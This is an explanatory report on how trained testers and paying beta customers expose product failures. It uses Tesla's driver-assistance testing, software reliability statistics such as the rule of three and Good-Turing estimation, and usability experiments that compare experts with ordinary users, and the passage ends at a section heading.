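# Paying Customers and Trained Testers as Sources of Safety Data

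## Who tests an unfinished product, and what each group can report

A developer can learn how an unfinished product fails from testers it has trained and from customers who use an early version in everyday life. The two groups may report quite different information about the same product. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), is a useful example because both groups drive with it.

Between June and November 2025, drivers trained and certified by Tesla tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities. They drove the 56.8 km Amsterdam route 99 times, taking about an hour and a half each time. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, the company looked for places with many roundabouts, trams, cyclists and difficult junctions, and joined them into one short route. The car passed each of these places unless the driver had to take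 over to keep the drive safe or legal. Takeovers elsewhere on the route did not count.

An owner in the same city might drive to work with the system on. Dutch owners have had that option since 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system. The RDW said the European software "differs substantially" from the American version (quoted in Electrek, 2026), so a Dutch owner makes a fairer comparison than a Californian one. The European version also has a different name, a change Moon (2026) reported in October in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*. The location of the owner's office determines which junctions the car meets. If the car hesitates at a roundabout, the owner may take over, or may wait because there is no hurry, and will probably have forgotten it by lunch. Tesla learns of the hesitation only if the owner complains or if the car's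 telemetry, the data it sends to its maker automatically, happens to capture it.

The driver on the circuit is a *trained tester*, someone the developer selects, instructs and usually pays to find or record failures under a set procedure. The car industry usually calls this person a *safety driver*, who supervises an automated test vehicle and takes over when necessary. The owner is a *beta customer*, a member of the public who uses an unfinished or newly released product for their own purposes and often pays for it.

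*Ethical Implications* (2019), a paper that measures Tesla's earlier Autopilot against a code of conduct for software engineers, describes beta products as going to customers who want to help test new features and know that some may not work. This report uses *beta customer* slightly more broadly, to include the many customers who just want to get to work and have no wish to test anything. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 North American users of Tesla's system, including a nurse, a cardiologist, two salespeople and an 80-year-old retired professor. Fifteen reported usage of 90% or more, and ten named YouTube as a source of information about the system. The researchers found most participants through social media and personal referral, so they are probably keener than the average owner.

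Owners and test drivers differ most in their preparation. The owner's preparation in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* consists of opening a touchscreen menu and reading the user agreements. The 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* required manufacturers to run a training course for test drivers of more highly automated cars and to send the state an outline of it.

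### The groups in between

Most developers also use people who fit neither description well. Employees take the product home and use it in their daily lives. Developers pick trusted users for their experience or patience and give them a version weeks before everyone else. Crowdworkers do short paid tasks through an online platform, and outside researchers collect a bounty for each flaw they can demonstrate.

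| Group | Skill and instructions | Motive | Numbers and hours | Who bears the harm of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained testers | High skill, written procedure | Wages | Few people, full working days | Themselves; bystanders if the test is in public |
| Employees using their own product | Know the product well, few instructions | Work, pride, sometimes pressure | Up to the size of the firm, everyday use | Themselves and their households; bystanders |
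| Selected trusted users | Mixed skill, light guidance | Early access, influence | Dozens to thousands, everyday use | Themselves and their customers or passengers; bystanders |
| Paid crowdworkers | Mixed skill, narrow instructions | Pay per task | Hundreds or thousands, minutes each | Mostly themselves |
| Outside researchers paid per flaw | Often very high skill, rules on what is off limits | Bounty, reputation | Few active at a time, irregular hours | Usually nobody, if they keep to a test account |
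| Beta customers | Any level, a user agreement | Their own errands | Up to millions, everyday use | Themselves; bystanders |

The table is only roughly a scale, because a bounty hunter may be more skilled than anyone on the developer's staff yet take no orders about where to look, while a crowdworker follows a tight script with no special skill. Motive also shapes what people bother to report. Someone paid per flaw has a reason to file every flaw that pays and ignore the rest. A crowdworker on a fixed fee has a reason to finish quickly, and an enthusiast with early access may overlook many flaws to keep that access.

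Tesla's 611 runs in the six cities add up to about 22,900 km if every run covered its full route, perhaps what two private cars cover in a year. The company scored over 230,000 encounters with traffic lights, crosswalks, roundabouts and similar features on those runs, roughly ten per kilometre. Owners around the world had driven more than 10.5 billion km with the system on, according to Tesla's dashboard, but nobody scored that driving junction by junction.

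### Driving, software and AI models

In driving, the meaning of "test" depends on what the finished product expects of the person in the driver's seat. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and two of them matter most here. At **Level 2** the system steers and controls speed at once, but a human must supervise it constantly. The person in the seat is driving, in the wording of SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Tesla's system is Level 2, and the RDW is blunt that a car fitted with it "is not self-driving". At **Level 4** the system does all the driving itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and according to SAE (2022) "will not require you to take over". Waymo's taxis, which carry no driver, work this way.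 (Level 3, in between, drives itself but may ask the human to step in.)

A car's level describes who is meant to be responsible, so making the system more capable does not by itself raise its level. A Level 4 prototype often has a safety driver who watches the road and stands ready to intervene. To a bystander, this looks the same as an owner supervising a Level 2 car. But the safety driver is a temporary precaution that the developer hopes to show the car can do without, whereas the owner is a permanent part of the Level 2 design. A takeover by the safety driver therefore counts against the product in a way that a takeover by the owner need not.

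California's rules follow this division. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, applies to vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, and a prototype remains an "autonomous test vehicle" with or without a person inside to monitor it. The definitions distinguish the "test driver", who must be able to take control immediately, from the "end user", who owns or leases the car and is not its manufacturer. For these purposes, the owner of a Level 2 car is an ordinary driver.

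Unfinished versions of ordinary software have long been called *alpha* or *beta*. An alpha version is an early one that the developer's own staff test, often while features are still missing. A beta version normally has all its features and an unknown number of bugs, and people outside the company test it, either by invitation or through an open download. The words come from IBM, which ran an "A" test before announcing a product and a "B" test before manufacturing it. IBM did not use either word for testing by customers. Customers were already paying to try unfinished software in the early 1980s, when a "pioneer edition" of WordVision, a word processor for the IBM PC, sold for $49.95. The beta label is also a poor guide to how many people use a product. Gmail was in wide use for years before Google removed the label in 2009.

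For AI models, the sequence usually starts with *red teaming*, in which assigned people deliberately try to make the model behave badly so that the developer can fix the failures. They may be staff, contractors or outside specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. In many cases a *limited preview* comes next, in which the developer opens the model to chosen companies, researchers or subscribers, often with caps on use. *General release* lets in anyone who signs up. Unlike a car, an AI model has no fixed purpose, so the developer cannot list in advance how customers will use it. One person drafts a lease with it, and another gives it access to a company's email and lets it work overnight.

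### Failure modes, rates and severity

A developer who asks how safe a product is may want to know which *failure modes* it has, how often each occurs in real use (its *rate*), and how bad each is when it occurs (its *severity*). A failure mode is one distinct way in which a product goes wrong, however often it happens. Examples are turning into a bus lane, losing an unsaved document, and inventing a legal case.

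Scott Moura, a Berkeley engineer who uses Tesla's system for about half of his driving, told the San Francisco Chronicle, in remarks repeated by TechSpot, that the car sometimes moves over for a motorway exit later than he would. A fault like that might occur weekly and delay the driver by a few minutes each time, while a failure to see a pedestrian in low sun might occur once in many millions of miles and kill someone. A list of failure modes without rates doesn't show how much more often the first fault occurs.

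In *debug testing*, developers choose inputs that are likely to expose faults, so that they can find many failure modes. To measure failure rates, they need *operational testing*, in which they run the product as its real users do. Tesla's fixed routes are much closer to debug testing, and the company states that the routes are not statistically representative of the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

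A rate needs a denominator, and the general word for it is *exposure*: the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. For cars the unit is usually miles, for an app it might be sessions, for a chatbot conversations. Then

rate = number of failures ÷ exposure.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Suppose one company drives 20 million miles and reports 40 crashes, while another drives 1 million miles and reports 10. The first company has four times as many crashes, but its rate is 2 per million miles, compared with 10 per million for the second.

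The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received reports of 130 crashes of vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems between July 2021 and mid-May 2022. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) notes that companies did not have to disclose how many vehicles they ran or how far those vehicles traveled, so it gives no crash rate, and the count is hard to interpret without one.

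The numerator, the number of reported crashes, can be wrong as well. Private individuals own most Level 2 cars, and according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed telemetry may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not, because it knows about more of them. This gap is small with trained testers because recording failures is their job.

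Even a correct takeover rate applies only to the kind of driving it was measured on. Suppose a driver has to take over at one roundabout in a hundred on a test route. An owner who passes four roundabouts a day on 220 working days meets 880 a year and might expect about nine takeovers, while an owner who commutes by motorway might expect none. Both figures assume that the owners' roundabouts are as hard as those on the test route, which is doubtful if somebody chose the test roundabouts for being hard. The owners' data has the opposite weakness. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, any of which may influence when a driver switches the system on.

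Severity is the hardest of the three to observe during a test, because a good tester prevents the harm. When a safety driver brakes, nobody learns for certain whether the car would have stopped by itself, clipped a mirror or hit a child. Tesla's fixed-route criterion counts takeovers for safety and takeovers to avoid a traffic offence alike as a "fail", so someone must still judge which ones were dangerous. Crash reports avoid that guesswork, but only because the damage has already happened. Of the 130 crashes reported to NHTSA, 108 involved no reported injury and one involved serious injuries.

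### Who can be hurt

Three kinds of person can pay that price: the tester, the customer and the bystander.

Trained testers take the risk as part of a job, with some instruction about it and an employer responsible for their working conditions. A safety driver risks a collision, a red teamer is more likely to face weeks of reading vile material, and someone testing a spreadsheet risks very little.

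The customer has also agreed to something, though how much is debatable. Jake Fisher, who directed car testing at Consumer Reports, said in its article *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, about a 2021 version of the system, that "consumers are simply paying to be test engineers". Mukherjee and colleagues go further and argue that these owners are themselves a vulnerable group, since they bear legal and moral responsibility for a machine without the training or information to supervise it well. However, an owner can turn the system off at any moment and does get something for the money, as a paid tester gets wages for the work. A software fault usually loses the customer a file or an afternoon, but a chatbot's mistake could lead to a bad medical decision.

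A *bystander* is a person who can be harmed by a test without having agreed to it. The term includes pedestrians and cyclists, but it is broader than "vulnerable road user", the regulator's category for people outside a car or truck, because it also includes a family driving in the next lane. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a newly released AI model to write emails is also a bystander.

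Using trained testers does not remove the risk to bystanders. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver aboard struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in the Phoenix area. It is also not always obvious who counts as a bystander. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco and a Tesla beta customer, told the Chronicle that he relies on Tesla's system about 95% of the time. A passenger who books a ride with a driver like him has paid for a taxi and may not know that software is steering it. California DMV rules let members of the public ride in an autonomous test vehicle only if they ride free, but those rules don't cover Level 2 cars, so their passengers can be charged full fare.

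## The statistics of ordinary use and deliberate fault-finding

Customers do operational testing by using the product, while trained testers mostly do debug testing. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared the two mathematically in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asking which one leaves the better product once the developer has fixed every failure that came up.

Earlier studies had mostly judged a testing method by its chance of producing at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues thought this misleading, because a tester can find plenty of failures that few users would have met. They instead considered how often the repaired program would fail in ordinary use.

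Software engineers disagreed sharply about whether to test programs by simulating ordinary use or by deliberately looking for faults, which is called debug testing. Those who followed a method called Cleanroom wrote their programs with mathematical care and largely gave up debug testing. Instead, they ran each program on random inputs in the proportions of real use, and argued that this would catch the most frequent failures first. Boris Beizer, a critic of the method, replied that it led to "false confidence". According to Frankl and colleagues, the idea of giving up debug testing also disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software.

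### How long a fault survives

Suppose a product has several faults, each behind one failure mode, and the developer fixes a fault as soon as it shows itself. The calculation needs four quantities:

- pᵢ is the probability that fault number i causes a failure in one ordinary use.
- dᵢ is the probability that one tester session triggers fault number i.
- N is the number of ordinary uses so far.
- T is the number of tester sessions so far.

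Fault i stays hidden through one ordinary use with probability 1 − pᵢ, and through N independent uses with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. If it is still there afterwards, it adds pᵢ to the chance that the next use fails. If the developer has fixed it, it adds nothing. On average, then, it contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Adding this up over all the faults, which is what the sign Σ means, gives the remaining failure probability per use:

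after N ordinary uses: Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

after T tester sessions: Σ pᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

Both lines begin with pᵢ because customers will use the product afterwards, whoever tested it. They differ in the chance that the fault remains after testing.

If one ordinary use has a small probability p of triggering a particular fault, and one tester session has a small probability d, then N ordinary uses are more likely than T sessions to expose the fault when p × N is larger than d × T. Frankl and colleagues use the same comparison to account for cost. If a tester session costs as much as 50 ordinary uses, it is worth the money only if it is more than 50 times as likely as one ordinary use to trigger the fault.

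When a program has several faults, testers can find many of them and still improve its reliability only a little. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one big fault that causes a failure once in 100 uses and five small ones that each cause a failure once in 1,000, for a total failure probability of 0.015. To get this down to 0.01, the developer must fix either the big fault or all five small ones. Six ordinary uses have only a 9% chance of revealing a failure. Six debug tests, one in each part of the program, have a 97% chance if each test aimed at a small fault has even odds of hitting it. Yet the debug tests reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary uses, because any ordinary use could hit the big fault but only one of the debug tests could.

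Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version of this "the debugger's nightmare", in which testers fix one trivial fault after another and the product hardly improves.

The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, there are 20 faults, and testers are good at finding the biggest but almost never find the other 19. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves a lower failure probability than operational testing, 0.00226 against 0.00250. The two methods are equal at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the failure probability is 0.0019 with debug testing and 0.0007 with operational testing, because the debug testers have long since fixed the one fault they were good at finding.

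These calculations depend on the generous assumptions, which Frankl and colleagues acknowledge, that somebody notices every failure and that every fix works and breaks nothing else. Customers miss or ignore failures more often than paid testers do. Clean fixes are hard for any developer, and especially for one who repairs an AI model by retraining it, since retraining does not remove exactly one fault. The calculations for ordinary use also require that early customers resemble later ones. Enthusiasts who join a beta may drive different roads and open different files from the people who buy the product two years later.

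### Three faults, two groups

Frankl and colleagues count all failures equally, regardless of severity. Accounting for severity can reverse the ranking of paying customers and trained testers, as a made-up example shows.

An office program has three faults. Fault A freezes the screen, and Fault B wipes a shared folder. Fault C garbles printouts on an old printer that the test laboratory doesn't own, so the testers can never trigger it. A frozen screen or a garbled printout does 1 unit of harm, and a wiped folder does 1,000.

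In the first plan, the developer releases the program immediately and customers use it 100,000 times. In the second, testers first run 1,000 sessions on dummy files, where a wiped folder hurts nobody, and then customers use the program 100,000 times. The developer fixes each fault after its first failure, so a fault can do harm only once. Its expected harm is therefore its severity times the chance that customers ever trigger it. Without testing, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one use triggers the fault and N is the number of customer uses. Testing first multiplies this by (1 − d)ᵀ, the chance that the fault gets past all T test sessions, where d is the chance that one session finds it.

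| Fault | p per use | d per session | Harm per failure | Expected harm, customers only | Expected harm, testers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (frozen screen) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B (wiped folder) | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 95.2 | 0.004 |
| C (garbled printout) | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | about 97 | about 1.4 |

Nearly all the difference comes from the wiped folder. Customers have only about a 10% chance of triggering it in 100,000 uses, but 10% of 1,000 units is still 100 units. The testers are almost certain to find it, since the chance that they miss it in all 1,000 sessions is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

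Counting failures alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The program starts with a failure probability of about 0.0011 per use. The testers' 1,000 sessions alone reduce this to about 0.0005, while the customers' 100,000 uses alone reduce it to about 0.0000009, some 500 times lower. After the customers have finished, the screen no longer freezes and the printouts are almost certainly fine, but there is a 90% chance that the program can still wipe a folder. After the testers have finished, the program can no longer wipe the folder, but the old printer still garbles its pages and there is a 37% chance that the screen still freezes.

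The testers' advantage depends on how good they are at finding B. If each session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering B, instead of 1 in 100, the total expected harm when testers go first rises from 1.4 to about 36 units. At 1 in 10,000 it is about 87, and the testing is hardly worth the effort. A developer would struggle to tell which case applied, because the testers' records don't show their success rate on a fault they have never found.

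The result depends at least as much on the dummy files. If the testers worked on real shared folders, a failure in a session would do as much damage as one at a customer's office. The testers would almost certainly wipe a folder, and the second plan would do about 1,002 units of harm over these 100,000 uses, ten times as much as releasing the program untested. Over ten million uses, customers would have wiped a folder anyway, so the two plans would do about the same harm. The plans break even over 100,000 uses if a failure in a session does just under 10% as much damage as one at a customer's office. Above that, the untested release does less harm. A red teamer who asks a model for a dangerous recipe in a closed account is close to the dummy-file case. A safety driver who seeks out difficult crossings among real pedestrians is close to it only if the driver brakes in time.

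The figures also assume that customers report every failure. If the developer hears of only one failure in ten, each fault does harm for longer, and the totals rise to about 116 units without testers and 10 with them.

### Faults that almost nobody meets

Real software has many faults at least as rare as Fault B, which fails once in a million uses. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of when the company's customers should install fixes for faults they had not yet run into. He assumed each fault had its own failure rate and estimated the spread of those rates from service records. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers found early in the life of the code. About a third of the faults caused errors only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini,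 1993) quotes this figure as dramatic evidence of how unequal faults are.

An office that ran such a program day and night for 50 years would have about a 1% chance of meeting any particular one of these faults. If 100,000 offices ran it, one of them would meet that fault every two or three weeks. Waiting for users to find rare faults can therefore work for a product with a huge customer base, but hardly works for one with a few hundred customers. Rare faults also add up. A program with a thousand of them would fail in each office about once every five years, and almost every failure would come from a fault that office had not met before.

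Adams concluded that once a piece of code had been used for some hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to repair most of the remaining faults only when they caused failures, partly because every fix can introduce a new fault. That advice is sensible when a failure wastes an afternoon, but poor for a fault like the one that wiped the folder. A developer who has never seen a fault cause a failure cannot tell which kind it is.

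Debugging in the order in which failures appear also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. By 130 failures, the testers had run the system for nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

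In ordinary use, the term p(1 − p)ᴺ is small for very frequent faults, which users will already have exposed, and for very rare ones, which hardly ever cause a failure. It is largest when p is about 1/N, where it equals about 0.37/N. The remaining failure probability therefore can't be more than 0.37/N times the number of faults the product began with. *Software Reliability Evaluation* presents the same limit as a cautious estimate of the average time to failure. For three faults and 100,000 uses, the limit is about 1 failure in 90,000 uses. This is much worse than the true figure in the office example, but the developer can calculate it without knowing any of the individual rates. No such limit exists for tester sessions, because a fault can be common among customers and still have a d of zero.

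### What a clean record proves

Tests often end with no serious failure. The *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

The derivation takes three lines. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have been a 5% fluke:

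(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. So after 1,000 clean uses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that a program wipes folders less than once in a million uses would require about three million uses without a wiped folder.

Tesla's runs on its European test circuits total about 14,200 miles. Even if every mile passed without a crash and the circuits were typical roads, the upper bound on the crash rate would be about 21,000 per 100 million miles. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The runs can show which junctions the car handles badly, but the mileage is far too small to establish how often it crashes.

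Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far more miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

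And 275 million is the cheerful answer, because it allows for no deaths at all. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are actually better than people takes longer still:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
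| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated all the figures in the table at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Their hundred cars would need 518 years to meet that standard for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release in terms of deaths and injuries, and recommended supplementing it with simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot programmes.

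A fleet of customers' cars can reach these distances. Tesla's owners have accumulated about 6.5 billion miles, but with a human supervising and across many versions of the software. A supervised mile tests the car and the driver together, and strictly speaking, a new version restarts the count from zero.

Even a large fleet can't verify the reliability targets for aircraft in any practical time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

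Butler and Finelli also considered a short cut, the *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as developers remove bugs and extrapolates to the rate after the latest repair. They fitted one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs. Even if the curve continued to hold, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

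Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Take an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and who then watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds of another thousand, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another ten thousand. An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence, such as a long record with very similar products, can justify better odds. But to believe in a typical life of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer would need to have believed in it more or less from the start.

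Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a bad fix can make a product worse by any amount, so only the clean record since the last change counts. They add that the same operating system may be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. The standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

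Frankl and colleagues argue that debug testing is the only approach with some hope of finding the remaining faults in extremely reliable software, because ordinary use will almost never trigger them. But when testers stop finding failures, the developer cannot tell whether no faults remain or the testers have run out of ideas, so debug testing cannot substitute for a clean record in ordinary use.

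### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a failure somebody has thought of in advance, such as a death or a wiped folder. A developer may also want to know how likely the next use is to produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this kind of probability in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

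The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next use will produce a new failure mode is f₁/n, where n is the number of uses logged and f₁ is the number of failure modes that occurred exactly once. If customers log 100,000 uses and the developer finds 40 failure modes, 12 of which occurred only once, the estimate is 12 in 100,000, or about 1 in 8,300.

It works because a log full of one-offs suggests many more rare failures waiting their turn, while a log in which every mode has appeared dozens of times suggests that few are left. The algebra is short too. Fault i shows up exactly once in n uses with probability n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all faults gives the expected number of one-offs, and dividing by n leaves

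Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is Frankl and colleagues' sum for ordinary use, with one use fewer. Counting the faults seen exactly once therefore estimates how much undiscovered faults still add to the failure probability, even though every pᵢ is unknown.

The log has to come from real use, or from a fair sample of it. If the developer counts one-offs in tester sessions, the same algebra gives Σ dᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹, the chance that the *next tester session* finds something new. That helps a manager decide whether to pay for another week of testing, but it has no fixed relation to what customers will meet. In the office example, the testers' estimate would fall towards zero while the old printer kept garbling one page in 10,000.

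The method also conflicts with fixing faults promptly. If the developer fixes every fault after its first failure, none can recur, so every failure mode in the log will be a one-off and the estimate will be far too high. To get a fair count, the developer has to leave one version unchanged for a while and record the repeats. Leaving faults unfixed is reasonable when they freeze a screen but hard to defend when they injure people.

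Even a fair count does not measure severity, and it depends heavily on luck when dangerous faults are few. In about nine out of ten logs of 100,000 customer uses, the office program would show many frozen screens and garbled printouts but no failure that occurred exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though the folder-wiping fault was still present.

### Evidence per unit of risk

A developer choosing between more testers and more customers has to weigh what each would reveal against whom each might hurt. *Evidence per unit of risk* puts the two into a ratio:

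evidence per unit of risk = evidence gained ÷ expected harm

The expected harm should include harm to testers, customers and bystanders. Two reasonable measures of the evidence in the numerator are the number of new failure modes found and the reduction in uncertainty about how often the product fails in ordinary use, such as the drop in the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

We can take figures for both from the office example, with one change. The ratio would be infinite if sessions outside the testers' were harmless, so we assume that 1% of the harm occurs in them.

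| | 1,000 tester sessions | 100,000 customer uses, no testers before | 100,000 customer uses after the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10 units | 97 units | 1.4 units |
| Failure modes found, on average | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Modes found per unit of harm | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Upper bound on the rate of a failure that did not occur | none | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

On an untested program, the testers find about eight times as many failure modes per unit of harm as the customers do. The customers provide much better evidence about the rate of failure in ordinary use, because the testers' sessions put no bound on it at all. Choosing tests that are likely to cause failures helps testers find failure modes, but estimating a rate requires an unbiased choice of tests. A test driver who suspects that faded lane markings confuse a car may prove it in an afternoon without learning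 anything about how many commuters drive on faded markings. A million miles of ordinary commuting might reveal no new failure mode and still greatly lower the upper bound on the failure rate.

The last column is the most useful to a developer. Customer use after testing lowers the upper bound as much as it would have without testing, with about a seventieth of the harm to customers. Including the harm that leaked out during testing, the whole programme causes about 11 units of harm instead of 97. The harm done in learning a failure rate from customers depends heavily on which faults they meet during that time.

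Each additional clean use also provides less information than the one before. The first 1,000 clean uses bring the upper bound down to 3 in 1,000, and the next 1,000 only halve it. But if the product still has the same faults, the second 1,000 uses are just as dangerous as the first. This is one reason to enlarge the group of users in steps, basing the size of each step on the record so far.

In practice, the hardest part is estimating the denominator, expected harm. The office example gives it in a table, but a real developer has to estimate it before the test. It depends on faults that nobody has found yet, so the first estimate is bound to be a guess based on similar products. An underestimate is most dangerous when customers use the product before trained testers do, because fault B looks harmless until someone loses a folder.

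## Experiments that compare experts, ordinary users and crowds

In the office example, each tester session had an assumed 1 in 100 chance of exposing the fault that wiped folders. Researchers can measure chances like this by giving different people the same product and counting the problems each person finds. Most of these experiments test usability, where a failure confuses people or wastes their time, and few test safety. Their ordinary users are recruits doing a set task, so they only roughly represent beta customers.

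### Students and specialists on a telephone bank

In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) asked 64 people to look for faults in an automated telephone banking service. They used *heuristic evaluation*, which means judging a design against a short list of recognised usability principles, such as giving the user feedback. This is a form of debug testing because the evaluators deliberately look for faults.

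The group consisted of 31 computer science students with no formal knowledge of interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double specialists" who also knew telephone services. They all read the same printed dialogue, in which a customer tries to move $1,000 between accounts. The customer keys in a ten-digit account number and the amount in cents, then confirms the transfer. The service announces only after this confirmation that the customer has no access to the function.

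The dialogue had 16 known problems. The table shows the share of each group that found each of four problems, and the average share across all 16.

| Problem | Students | Specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error message comes much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| The customer must enter dollars as cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| The customer must press # where the system has no need of it | 3% | 32% | 71% |
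| The error message offers no way to solve the problem | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| Average of all 16 | 22% | 41% | 60% |

More than half of the students found each of the three problems that Nielsen ranked as most serious. Specialist knowledge helped much more with spotting the needless # key, a nuisance that people who have worked on telephone services know to look for. Even among the double specialists, four out of five overlooked the missing advice in the error message.

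Nielsen also calculated what share of the problems groups of different sizes would find. Five students who each found 22% of the 16 problems found 51% together. They would have found 71% if all the problems had been equally easy to find, but they kept finding the same obvious ones. It took 14 students to find more than 75%. Three to five specialists found 74% to 87%, and two or three double specialists found 81% to 90%.

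None of the 31 students noticed that the service used "enter" and "press" for the same action. This inconsistency is trivial, but a crowd of similar people could all miss a serious fault too.

The percentages are probably too high for everyone, because Nielsen compiled the list of problems from what the evaluators noticed, including six that he had missed himself. The list omits any problem that all 64 people missed. Since the evaluators were reading a transcript, the experiment measures how well people predict a customer's difficulties, which may differ from the actual ones.

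### Expert inspection against a test with users

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) included people who used the product, a beta version of HP-VUE, a visual interface that Hewlett-Packard was developing for the UNIX operating system. Four interface specialists inspected it over two weeks, alongside their other work. Separately, six regular PC users who did not know UNIX spent about three hours learning the program and two hours on ten set tasks, while a usability testing professional recorded their difficulties.

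Seven raters then scored every problem from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical), and Jeffries and colleagues divided the problems into thirds by average score. The raters considered how often a problem would occur and how many users it would affect, so their scores mix severity with rate.

| | Four specialists | Test with six users |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems found | 105 | 31 |
| Of these, in the most severe third | 28 | 18 |
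| Of these, in the least severe third | 52 | 2 |
| Person-hours of evaluators' time | 35 | 199 |
| Severity points per person-hour | 12 | 0.7 |

Problems found in the user test were about twice as likely to be severe as those the specialists found. But the specialists found more severe problems in total, and nearly nine times as many per person-hour. Two teams of three software engineers found 35 problems each. The team working from written guidelines found 12 problems in the most severe third, and the team walking through typical tasks step by step found 9.

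The user test's reports contained phrases such as "users had trouble", so the raters could tell where the reports came from. They may have taken these reports more seriously and given them higher severity scores as a result. Jeffries and colleagues point out that taking them more seriously would be reasonable.

The two methods also found different kinds of problems. About 70% of the problems from the user test would bother people every time they used the program, compared with half of those the specialists found. Only 6% of the user-test problems involved one part of the program conflicting with another, although such inconsistencies made up a quarter of all the problems. Someone working on a single task has little chance to notice that two distant menus work differently.

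The totals don't show how many new problems a user test would add for a developer who has already paid for an expert inspection, because Jeffries and colleagues merged duplicates only within each group. The costs are also for a user test with an observer. Each user costs far less in a beta programme, which has no observer, but the developer loses the person who noticed most of these problems.

### Many hurried testers or one patient one

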